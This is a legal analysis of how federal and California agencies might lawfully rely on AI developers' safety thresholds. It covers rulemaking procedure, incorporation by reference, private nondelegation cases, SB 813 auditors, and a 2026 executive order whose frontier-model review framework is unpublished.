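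If a low score makes an investigation or lawsuit more likely, the checklist is probably an underground regulation. The staff would be treating SB 53 as though it required thresholds as strict as OpenAI's, which it doesn't. *Stoneham v. Rushen* (1982) is a closer precedent than the breath test. In that case, the prison department argued that its points system for classifying inmates was internal management, but a California appeals court disagreed because the system significantly affected the prisoners. A Florida court took a similar view of a tax agency's training manual. *Challenging Agency Statements Defined as a Rule* explains that the manual was a rule because it was the auditors' only guide and left them no discretion.

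The state's best defence might be the exemption for investigation criteria. That exemption suits a list of warning signs for tax fraud, because a fraudster who saw the list could avoid them. It suits this checklist less well, because a developer that saw it might tighten its thresholds. But a developer could also copy OpenAI's wording without changing how it tests or releases models, so the defence has some chance. This makes the checklist the most uncertain of the three cases, even if the scores clearly influence the staff.

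Larkfield might also never learn that the checklist existed. The ban covers standards that an agency uses without publishing them, but a developer needs some evidence before it can complain, perhaps from a former employee or documents in a lawsuit. If the attorney general sued over a framework with a low score, the court would have to ignore the score and decide whether the framework contained what SB 53 requires.

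## What happens when an agency relies on a company's threshold

Companies have already written most of the detailed limits on AI capabilities that a government agency could use. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that governments know little about frontier models beyond what developers choose to disclose. Federal policy also favours private standards. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress support existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to make AI rules, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

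A company's threshold remains a private standard if officials only read it and learn from it. It enters public law when they use it to decide what someone must do. They might cite it as evidence in one case, write it into a contract, make it part of a regulation, or apply it to every developer without announcing that they do. Only the last is unlawful almost by definition, but the others have conditions that an agency could easily miss.

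### Evidence in one case

Suppose Congress gave a federal agency the power to block AI releases that create an unreasonable danger, and the agency wanted to stop one of Larkfield's rivals from releasing a model without classifiers. The agency could cite Larkfield's framework as evidence that specialists consider such a model dangerous and such classifiers feasible, as the hospital could in its negligence claim. The rival could answer that Larkfield is unusually cautious, or that its own model works differently. If the agency held a formal hearing and relied on a material fact without evidence in the record, the Administrative Procedure Act would entitle the rival to a chance to rebut that fact. The agency's order would rest on the statute and the evidence, and Larkfield's threshold would not be legally binding on anyone.

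The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that a federal agency may develop general policy case by case instead of by regulation. The agency could therefore reach the same conclusion about the next model and cite its first decision. As with any policy statement, it would still have to let the next developer argue that Larkfield's level is the wrong measure.

### A condition in a government contract

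A department that buys AI models can ask a seller to meet Larkfield's High-level safeguards, and the seller can refuse and lose the sale. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to contracts from notice and comment, so the department could agree to such a clause with one company without that process. Requiring the clause in every purchase would be a purchasing policy, and a separate procurement statute generally makes agencies publish such policies for comment at least 60 days before they take effect if they significantly affect contractors.

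Federal buyers already collect documents in which developers report their threshold findings. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, a market analysis for contractors, describes a memorandum that told agencies to require model, system or data cards from AI vendors and to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026. The memorandum's stated concern was ideological bias, and the requirement as GovWin describes it sets no capability threshold. But if a developer's system card reports that a model is below High, the government receives that finding as part of its purchase. If the developer knew the finding was false, it could face a claim under the False Claims Act.

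A contract applies only to the company that signs it. A department could widen the contract's effect by requiring sellers to apply Larkfield's safeguards to all their customers, including private ones. The more the clause covered sales unrelated to the government, the more it would look like regulation by an agency that has no power to regulate.

### A test that nobody announced

Suppose the agency's staff compare every planned release with Larkfield's High level and refuse any model that reaches that level and lacks classifiers. Their refusal letters cite only "unreasonable danger". Under the federal cases, this practice is probably a legislative rule adopted without notice and comment, and in California it would be an underground regulation.

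Section 552(a)(1) of title 5 of the United States Code creates a further problem because it requires agencies to publish their generally applicable rules, policy statements and interpretations in the Federal Register. An agency may not use an unpublished one to a person's disadvantage unless that person had actual and timely notice of it. Guidance is covered too, so the agency could not avoid this requirement by proving that its test needed no public comment. The fact that Larkfield's framework is on the internet would not help the agency either, because the rival could have read it without any reason to suspect that the government would apply it to other companies.

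### Incorporation by reference

An agency that wants to use Larkfield's threshold openly can make it part of a regulation by citing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Federal regulations often incorporate technical standards this way, such as those for pipelines and electrical equipment, to avoid printing thousands of pages of engineering detail in the Federal Register.

Section 552(a)(1) treats the cited material as published if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out the detailed requirements, which are in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the proposed rule, the agency must summarise the material and discuss how interested people can get it. The agency must request approval at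 least 20 working days before it submits the final rule, and must file a copy of the material with the Office before submitting. The regulation must give the document's title, date, edition, author and publisher, and state that the document is a requirement.

The Director reviews the availability and form of Larkfield's threshold, but not its merits. The agency itself must defend its choice of threshold with evidence in notice and comment. Incorporation only lets the agency adopt the threshold without printing its text.

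Developers publish their safety frameworks free of charge, while many standards organisations sell their documents, so availability should be easy to show. The Director also considers whether the people affected can use the document. Developers often keep test questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. If the High level depended on a secret test, a rival could read the definition but couldn't find out whether its own model was High. The agency would have to obtain the test, arrange for developers to take it under supervision, or choose a different measure. If the definition depended instead on the judgement of Larkfield's safety committee, the agency would need to specify who would make that judgement for other companies' models.

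Incorporation covers only the edition that the Director approved, not later amendments. To switch to a new edition, the agency must publish notice of the change, amend the Code of Federal Regulations and file the new text. Florida has a similar rule for its own agencies, which may incorporate a document only as it exists on the day they adopt the rule. A regulation that cited whatever the company later writes, rather than its current text, would let the company choose the standard instead of the agency.

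### Larkfield raises its High level

Version 2.1 of Larkfield's framework, dated 5 January, treats a model as High if it can build working attacks on at least 60% of the software flaws in a named test. After notice and comment, the agency incorporates that version into a rule that bars any developer from releasing a High model without classifiers. In September, Larkfield publishes version 2.2, which raises the threshold to 80%. A rival is about to release a model that scores 70% on the same test.

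The rival still needs classifiers because the regulation contains version 2.1. Larkfield also needs them for any of its own models that score 60% or more. Larkfield's amendment changes what the company must do under a state law like SB 53, but does not affect the federal rule.

If the agency agrees with Larkfield that 60% was too low, it must propose an amendment and seek public comment, which may take many months. Meanwhile, both companies must follow a figure the agency itself considers too low. That burden gives agency staff a reason to look for a shortcut.

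The agency might announce that "High" in its regulation had always meant Larkfield's current definition, so the figure was now 80%. The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *City of Idaho Falls v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2011), which concerned rent for federal land occupied by hydroelectric dams. A statute requires the Commission to set "reasonable annual charges" for that land. In 1987, after notice and comment, the Commission decided to base them on a fee schedule that the Forest Service used for roads, pipelines and power lines. The schedule sorted counties into eight zones, with land worth from $50 to $1,000 an acre. The Commission's regulation required its executive director to update the charges as the Forest Service changed its land values.

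For about twenty years the Forest Service adjusted the schedule only for inflation. In 2008 it replaced its own land survey with a census of farmland and created twelve zones, with values of up to $100,000 an acre. The Commission copied the new figures into its 2009 charges without asking for comments, and many dam operators faced much higher bills. The Commission argued that its method had not changed, because it had always used the Forest Service's schedule.

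The court rejected this argument and set the new charges aside. In 1987 the Commission had compared several methods and chosen the Forest Service's because of how it worked. It had rejected an index of farmland values. Its lawyer conceded that, under its new reading of the regulation, the Commission would have to accept that index if the Forest Service adopted it, which Judge Tatel called "absurd". The Commission also had its own duty to decide what was reasonable, and could not leave that decision to an agency with no responsibility for dams. The director could pass on only changes that the Forest Service had made using the original method. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Annual Charges for Use of Government Lands* records that the Commission later held a public inquiry before adopting a new rule.

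Larkfield's move from 60% to 80% is more like the Forest Service's adoption of a new method than the agency's adjustments for inflation. A regulation that copied the test into its own text could perhaps let staff replace flaws that had leaked into training data with others of equal difficulty. But making the test harder or raising the pass mark would require a new rulemaking.

*City of Idaho Falls* remains largely sound despite later changes in the law. The court cited a precedent that *Perez* later overturned, but it also found that the Commission had amended its rule in substance, and such an amendment still requires notice and comment. It reached that result even though it deferred heavily to the Commission's reading. Judges have deferred less readily since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), so an agency that reinterpreted "High" would probably find its reading harder to defend than the Commission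 did.

### Private delegation

The Forest Service was a public body with no dams of its own, whereas Larkfield sells the kind of model that the regulation covers. Suppose Larkfield's best model scores 45% and its rival's scores 55%. If the regulation automatically adopted every new version of the framework, Larkfield could lower the High level to 50% and force the rival, but not itself, to add classifiers.

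The Supreme Court dealt with a power of this kind in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. Producers that stayed out paid a heavy tax, most of which participants avoided. The Court struck the arrangement down as "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave private people power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* traces the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts private use of Congress's power, to this decision.

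Congress tried again and let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this version because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

The Amtrak cases concerned standards that a company and an agency wrote together. A 2008 statute told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write performance standards for Amtrak's trains. If they disagreed, an arbitrator could settle the standards. Freight railways own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and one that delayed Amtrak's trains could end up paying damages. The freight railways sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for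 this purpose, because the government had created it, appointed most of its board and largely funded it. The D.C. Circuit struck the scheme down again in 2016, holding that due process forbids giving a self-interested company, public or private, power to regulate its competitors. In 2018 it removed only the arbitration clause, so Amtrak could not impose standards without the Administration's agreement.

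In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the private body was a nonprofit company that helps run a fund for phone and internet access in poor and rural areas. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of certain revenue into the fund, and at the start of 2022 the rate was 25.2%. The nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. The Federal Communications Commission then reviews these figures and sets the rate. The challengers objected that the Commission rubber-stamped the estimates. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that it is enough that private recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

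Some critics doubt that the doctrine deserves separate treatment. The Reason Foundation's brief in the same case, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, argues that the Supreme Court has never held that delegations to private parties must be judged more strictly than delegations to public ones. Even if that is right, the due-process reasoning in the Amtrak litigation would apply to Larkfield, because that reasoning depends on whether the decision-maker is self-interested, not on whether it is private.

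### Which laws delegate power to a developer

A statute that makes each developer follow its own framework, as SB 53 does, gives no company power over another. The legislature created the duty, and Larkfield decides only what it promises. American law has long taken this approach elsewhere. For much of the twentieth century, for example, railways had to publish their own freight rates and charge only those.

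An opponent could reply that this looks like lawmaking by a private company, because Larkfield can rewrite at will a text whose breach carries a state penalty. But the coal producers in *Carter Coal* objected because their competitors could bind them. Larkfield has little basis for that objection, since it is setting its own duties. The hospital might object, because it loses protection when Larkfield raises its threshold. That is a good reason to want a stronger statute, but the hospital's own legal obligations stay the same.

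An agency that examines version 2.1 of Larkfield's framework and chooses to hold rivals to it doesn't delegate power either. In 1908, the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement, a statute that let a railway association choose the standard height for couplings on freight cars. Rivals could still challenge the rule as arbitrary or argue that the agency had no authority to make it.

Holding rivals to whatever threshold Larkfield writes next would be unconstitutional under *Carter Coal*. *Consumers' Research* does not change this, because no official would approve the new threshold. The agency could fix the constitutional problem by approving each new version, even if it never rejected one. But the Administrative Procedure Act would still require it to take comments and give reasons for each amendment. The constitutional limit is therefore easy to comply with, and the procedural one will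 matter more in most disputes.

A state that required rivals to follow Larkfield's current text would face a slightly different challenge, because the limit on Congress's power to delegate comes from Article I of the Constitution, which doesn't govern state legislatures. But the Court also relied on due process in *Carter Coal*, and states must follow both due process and their own constitutions.

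### Why a framework is not a consensus standard

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from private "voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) explains how agencies should apply this preference in regulation and procurement. An agency that uses something else generally has to send the Office an explanation, and the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) still included templates for these explanations in April 2026.

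The preference depends on how a body writes its standards. ASTM, a large standards organisation, says agencies should look for a process that is open, balanced and consensus-driven, and that gives participants due process. According to the circular, as quoted in the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings, due process includes notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and an impartial way of resolving conflicts. The process must also allow appeals.

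Larkfield's framework meets none of these conditions. The company's managers wrote it and the board approved it. Rivals first saw the text when everyone else did, and nobody outside the company can appeal. Publishing a document and inviting email about it would not change that, because Larkfield alone would still decide what to do with the replies.

If five developers agreed on a shared High level, they would remove the most obvious risk, that one company might set the limit to suit itself. But the group would still lack balance, because hospitals, security researchers and smaller companies would have no part in the decision. The minimum standards that the signatories of the White House Accord have promised for January 2027 will have the same problem unless the signatories let others help draft them.

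An agency may nevertheless adopt a single company's threshold. The circular lets agencies use other private standards, and the Office mentioned that this flexibility could help with emerging technologies. There appears to be no consensus standard for dangerous AI capabilities that an agency could use instead. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI but sets no capability level at which the organisation must hold back a model. An agency that chose Larkfield's level for this reason should say so, and should expect to replace it when a better process produces a standard.

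### Private bodies that the government approves

Several proposals would put a government-approved private body between the developer and the state. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes several such bodies that would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. Developers would choose whether to join, and the government could license as many bodies as it liked. Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", where private companies would develop and sell AI regulatory services. The usual argument for both is speed, because a specialist firm can revise a test in weeks.

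California enacted a modest version in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. An earlier draft would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They propose their own tests and methods when they apply. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

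Developers don't have to hire these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the hospital's suit, Larkfield could show the jury a favourable audit, and the hospital could answer that the auditor never tested the model without classifiers. Under the private-governance proposal, the suit would probably fail outright.

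These schemes raise few constitutional problems if the government keeps real control. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a private authority's power to write national horse-racing rules, because the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules. A licensed AI body would need similar supervision if its standards bound anyone who had not chosen to join, but California's auditors have no power to set such standards.

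The main objection is that private regulators may compete by being lenient. A developer that can choose among five certifiers has a reason to hire the one most likely to approve its model, which gives the other four a reason to be more lenient. Something similar happened with credit ratings. Federal regulations relied for decades on private agencies' bond ratings, while the banks that issued the bonds chose and paid the agencies. Many mortgage bonds with the highest rating collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress ordered regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules.

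The proposals address this danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* promises safeguards against a "race to the bottom". SB 813 forbids auditors to accept payment that depends on their findings, and requires the state to have procedures for suspending or removing an auditor whose conduct casts doubt on its integrity or competence. These measures would catch an auditor that sold favourable results, but would do less about one that honestly preferred easy tests and attracted clients for that reason. The supervising agency would have to judge the tests itself to spot the second kind of auditor, and the case for private regulators assumes that the agency can't.

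The national register of frontier models that Hadfield has separately proposed might help with this. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they had trained each model, which tests they had run and what they knew about its dangers. Officials could then compare several companies' results, and would be more likely to notice if one auditor's clients always passed. They would also depend less on any one company's idea of what counts as High.

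## The unpublished federal threshold for covered frontier models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a federal capability threshold and a framework for applying it. The government has published neither. Before the end of June, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend two models, and OpenAI had limited a launch at the government's request. Critics describe the result as a licensing system that Congress never authorised.

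### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The threshold concerns only cyber ability, so the ability to help someone design a pathogen would not make a model covered.

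The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* interprets it as giving the director the final word on which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

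Section 3(b) required the same departments to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

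Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though some early reports described them as a delay before public release. If the government received a model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March, and the public might have to wait longer. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. According to Mondaq, the White House had earlier considered a 90-day review.

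Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. However, section 5(c) denies everyone any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government solely for breaking section 3(c).

Developers can withhold unreleased models from the government, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The agency could presumably test any model it can buy or download.

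### Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a directive to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and it suspended public access to both models worldwide. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a nonprofit's lawsuit seeking related government records. Access to Mythos 5 was restored first, but only for organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The government did not disclose their names or how it chose them. On 30 June the Bureau lifted all controls on both models.

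OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the controls were still in place. It wrote that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements. Protect Democracy alleges, on information and belief, that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit distribution, but OpenAI's statement mentions only a request.

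The framework didn't exist yet. Whatever pressure these two companies felt in June, it did not come from a rule about covered frontier models.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. The next day the administration went through it with a group of AI companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

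The best evidence that the threshold exists comes from Protect Democracy's lawsuit. On 30 October the government gave the group an index of 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's detailed report on the index. There is no clear public sign that the White House had released the text by early December.

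The order is therefore the only official text on how the review works. Most other public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited such sources when it reported that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

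If that report is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. "National security risks" could include much more than cyber ability. The framework would also exclude open models, a limit the order doesn't mention, so coverage would depend partly on how a developer distributes a model. That exclusion would be an odd safety gap, because a developer can't withdraw an open model that other people have already downloaded.

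Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the administration feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They apparently did not see the final version's details until the August meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that companies left out of the briefing could struggle to decide whether to opt in. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the large developers that have read the rules. Those developers did have a better chance to comment than anyone else, but a company that isn't covered loses little by not knowing the procedure.

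### Whether the government is licensing models in fact

The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence broadly, as an agency permit, approval or "other form of permission". The name that officials give to a review therefore doesn't settle whether it is licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps amount to one together. Its case comes to this:

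1. The government decides which models need special treatment and who may use them early.
2. Developers hold back a general release until the government agrees to it.
3. A developer that went ahead without the government's agreement could expect a serious penalty.
4. A company that cannot safely sell its product until an official agrees needs a licence in fact, whatever the law calls it.
5. Therefore the federal government is licensing frontier models in fact.

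The NSA director decides when a model is covered, and agencies chose which organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On paper, though, the only consequence for the developer of a covered model is an invitation to share it, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold triggers safeguards.

The delay of GPT-5.6 is strong evidence for the second premise. OpenAI was ready and wanted to launch, and it publicly attributed the delay to the government. But one case is not enough to establish a system. Later launches are harder to interpret because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer waited for approval under a confidential framework or wasn't ready.

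The third premise relies on the June directive. The Center for American Progress calls it an implicit threat to every future frontier model and writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The second claim is doubtful because the Bureau acted ten days after the order and seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so it cannot have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The directive does show that the government can take a model away from its users in an afternoon and is willing to do so, which any developer will remember when it receives a request from the same government.

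### The disclaimer and the freedom to decline

The disclaimer of licensing in section 3(c), which supporters of the framework can cite, covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. Commerce could therefore issue the June directive without contradicting the order's text, even though the directive had much the same effect on Anthropic as a refused licence. The disclaimer still has some value, because an agency that told a developer it needed a permit could not cite the order as its authority.

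Developers can decline to take part in the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers do so. But Ropes & Gray warn that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations as their competitors join.

The argument that the framework works as a licence requires a penalty that officials control. Damage to a company's reputation doesn't count, since customers can prefer a reviewed model without any threat from the state. Suppose Larkfield declines to share its next model and releases it on schedule. If nothing happens, the framework is voluntary for Larkfield. If Commerce restricts the model because tests after the release show that it can break into power stations, Larkfield loses its market for a reason that would apply equally to a company that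 had joined. The framework works as a licence only if Commerce acts because Larkfield declined, or is more lenient with an equally dangerous model whose developer joined.

No public example clearly fits that last description. The evidence supports the narrower claim that in June and July 2026 two developers could not make their newest models generally available until federal officials agreed. That is a serious power for the government to hold without a clear statute. Whether it has become a standing system depends on how officials treat a developer that refuses, which the secrecy makes hard for outsiders to check.

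### The security case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. A test of hacking ability may contain unpatched software flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. Developers could also train a model on published questions, which would make its score meaningless. Even the threshold might be sensitive, because a precise one could reveal which attacks the NSA thinks American networks can't withstand.

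These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. The government could publish how long a review lasts, how a developer can contest a finding and what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner without exposing any flaw. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical while keeping some of its tests private, and the government could do something similar. In August an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, also distinguishes the classified benchmarks from the unclassified framework.

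Security concerns are a reason to black out some passages of the seven-page framework, but they hardly justify withholding all of it. Publishing the names of trusted partners could give foreign hackers a list of targets, and the framework might describe how the government protects developers' secrets.

### Challenging the order or the framework

A lawsuit against the order itself would probably fail at once. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the Act's procedures do not apply to his orders. A developer would also have trouble showing an injury. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by several states to presidential directives on postal voting because, according to Otto's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), the disputed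 sections required and forbade nothing outside the executive branch. Section 3 likewise gives instructions only to officials.

The framework is more open to legal challenge because the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are agencies. The challenger would need to show that the framework works as a binding rule despite its voluntary form, as the employers did in the OSHA inspection case. A developer could make a similar argument if it declined to take part and Commerce then threatened it, but would have almost no argument if it took part willingly.

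The government would then rely on the exemption in section 553 of the Act, which removes the duty of notice and comment to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function". The NSA belongs to the War Department, but the exemption depends on the function rather than the agency. In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a rule about civilian contractors who guarded a nuclear weapons test site. Measuring whether a model could serve as a cyberweapon is much more military than employing guards. Deciding when a company may sell that model to American hospitals is less military than measuring it, so a court might treat the benchmark and the release procedure differently.

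For the foreign affairs part, the government could cite Secretary of State Marco Rubio's March 2025 determination that all federal efforts to control the transfer of goods, data and technology across U.S. borders are a foreign affairs function. Courts do not have to accept this, and some have required the government to show that public comment would have had clearly undesirable international consequences. The determination also wouldn't cover a sale from one American company to another.

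Even if the exemption applied, it would excuse only the failure to seek public comment. The developer could still argue that the agencies had no power to create the framework. Section 558 of the Act forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue a substantive rule outside the authority Congress has given it. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has never identified a statute authorising the framework. If the framework required permission for a release, the lack of statutory authority would probably make it unlawful.

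The government would answer that it needs no special statute to accept help from volunteers, so most of the case would depend on whether developers can refuse. Officials could not easily defend the framework as an exercise of the export-control power, because they would be admitting that it had legal force behind it.

### The legal basis of the June directive

Protect Democracy's complaint, the most detailed legal account of the directive, says it was issued under an export-control authority but does not name the provision. The Bureau's permanent authority for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations. The directive must therefore rest on that Act unless the Bureau used an emergency power.

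The speed and the single recipient suggest that the Bureau acted by letter. Several parts of the regulations allow it to inform one company by letter that the company now needs a licence for a product, a destination or a type of customer. In August 2022 the Bureau used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. A letter takes effect without a new regulation, which would fit a deadline of ninety minutes.

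Export controls restrict foreign users, yet Anthropic's American customers also lost access, possibly because the regulations can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could hardly have checked the nationality of all its users in ninety minutes, so it may have had to block everyone.

Section 4821 of title 50 of the United States Code exempts functions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the provisions on judicial review as well as notice and comment, so it protects the Bureau far more than the military and foreign affairs exemption would. Anthropic could not have argued that the directive was arbitrary or that the Bureau should have published a rule first.

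A developer could argue that the Bureau had clearly exceeded its powers, but such claims seldom succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer challenged the Bureau's restrictions on exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because the company could not show that the Bureau had plainly violated the 2018 Act.

Anthropic would have a somewhat better argument than the manufacturer, because customers use Claude over the internet and never receive a copy of the model. The Bureau said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not itself an export. If access to Claude is a service of the same kind, it may fall outside the ordinary controls on exported software. The Bureau could reply that a model transfers technology when it explains how to attack a network. It could also point out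 that the 2018 Act lets it control Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence services, even when nothing is exported. A court reviewing only for plain error would probably accept one of these replies.

### Constitutional claims against the directive

Section 4821 doesn't mention the Constitution, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. Anthropic has already won a case on constitutional grounds. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in Northern California, struck down the War Department's decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied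 it notice and a hearing. She also found that the department had exceeded its authority under the procurement statute and acted arbitrarily.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she checked its explanation against the record. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum, which an official had written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The department had also abandoned the memorandum's main premise, that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them.

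In a suit over the June directive, Anthropic could raise retaliation and the lack of a hearing, but section 4821 would keep it from using the Administrative Procedure Act. To show retaliation, it would need evidence about this particular decision. The earlier dispute gives a reason for suspicion, but the Bureau had an explanation that doesn't depend on Anthropic's opinions, since Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed people well before June. The government can usually act first in an emergency if it allows a prompt challenge afterwards, which weakens the claim about the hearing, though eighteen days of controls without one would be harder to defend than the first ninety minutes.

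Anthropic could also challenge the directive as a restriction on speech. Export controls on encryption software led to two cases of this kind in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court had reached a similar result in *Bernstein* (1999), but it withdrew that decision before rehearing the case. Both cases involved code that professors wanted to publish. Anthropic keeps its code secret and sells answers, so it would have to persuade a court that producing those answers is protected speech, a question courts have not settled.

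Finally, the Bureau would argue that the case was moot because it had lifted the controls. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the government had taken him off its No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Anthropic could likewise argue that the Bureau had not ruled out imposing the same controls on its next model. Winning would protect Anthropic from a repeat of the controls, but normally would not compensate it for the sales it lost in June.

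### Penalties under a secret standard

Section 552(a)(1) of title 5 prevents an agency from using an unpublished general standard to a person's disadvantage, so it seems at first to cover a secret threshold. The Supreme Court drew on it in *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974). Ramon and Anita Ruiz, members of what was then called the Papago Tribe, lived about 15 miles outside their reservation in Arizona. They applied for federal assistance when a strike closed the mine where Ramon worked. The Bureau of Indian Affairs refused because its unpublished manual limited the payments to people living on reservations. The Court held that the Bureau could not use that limit against them.

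This rule would not apply to the NSA's threshold, because section 552 does not cover properly classified information. If the framework is unclassified, that exemption would not apply, but the rule still would not protect a developer that attended the August briefing. The statute protects only people without "actual and timely notice", and that developer has seen the terms.

Someone the government excluded has the best claim. Suppose a hospital asks to become a trusted partner so that it can test its own defences, and officials refuse because of criteria in the framework. Because the hospital never saw those criteria and was harmed by them, it could ask a court to stop officials from using them, as the Ruizes did. The government might answer that the developer made the choice, or that nobody has a right to early access to a private company's product. The first answer would depend on evidence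 the hospital doesn't have. The second is stronger, but the Ruizes also faced an undisclosed condition on something they had requested, and the statute covers anyone "adversely affected".

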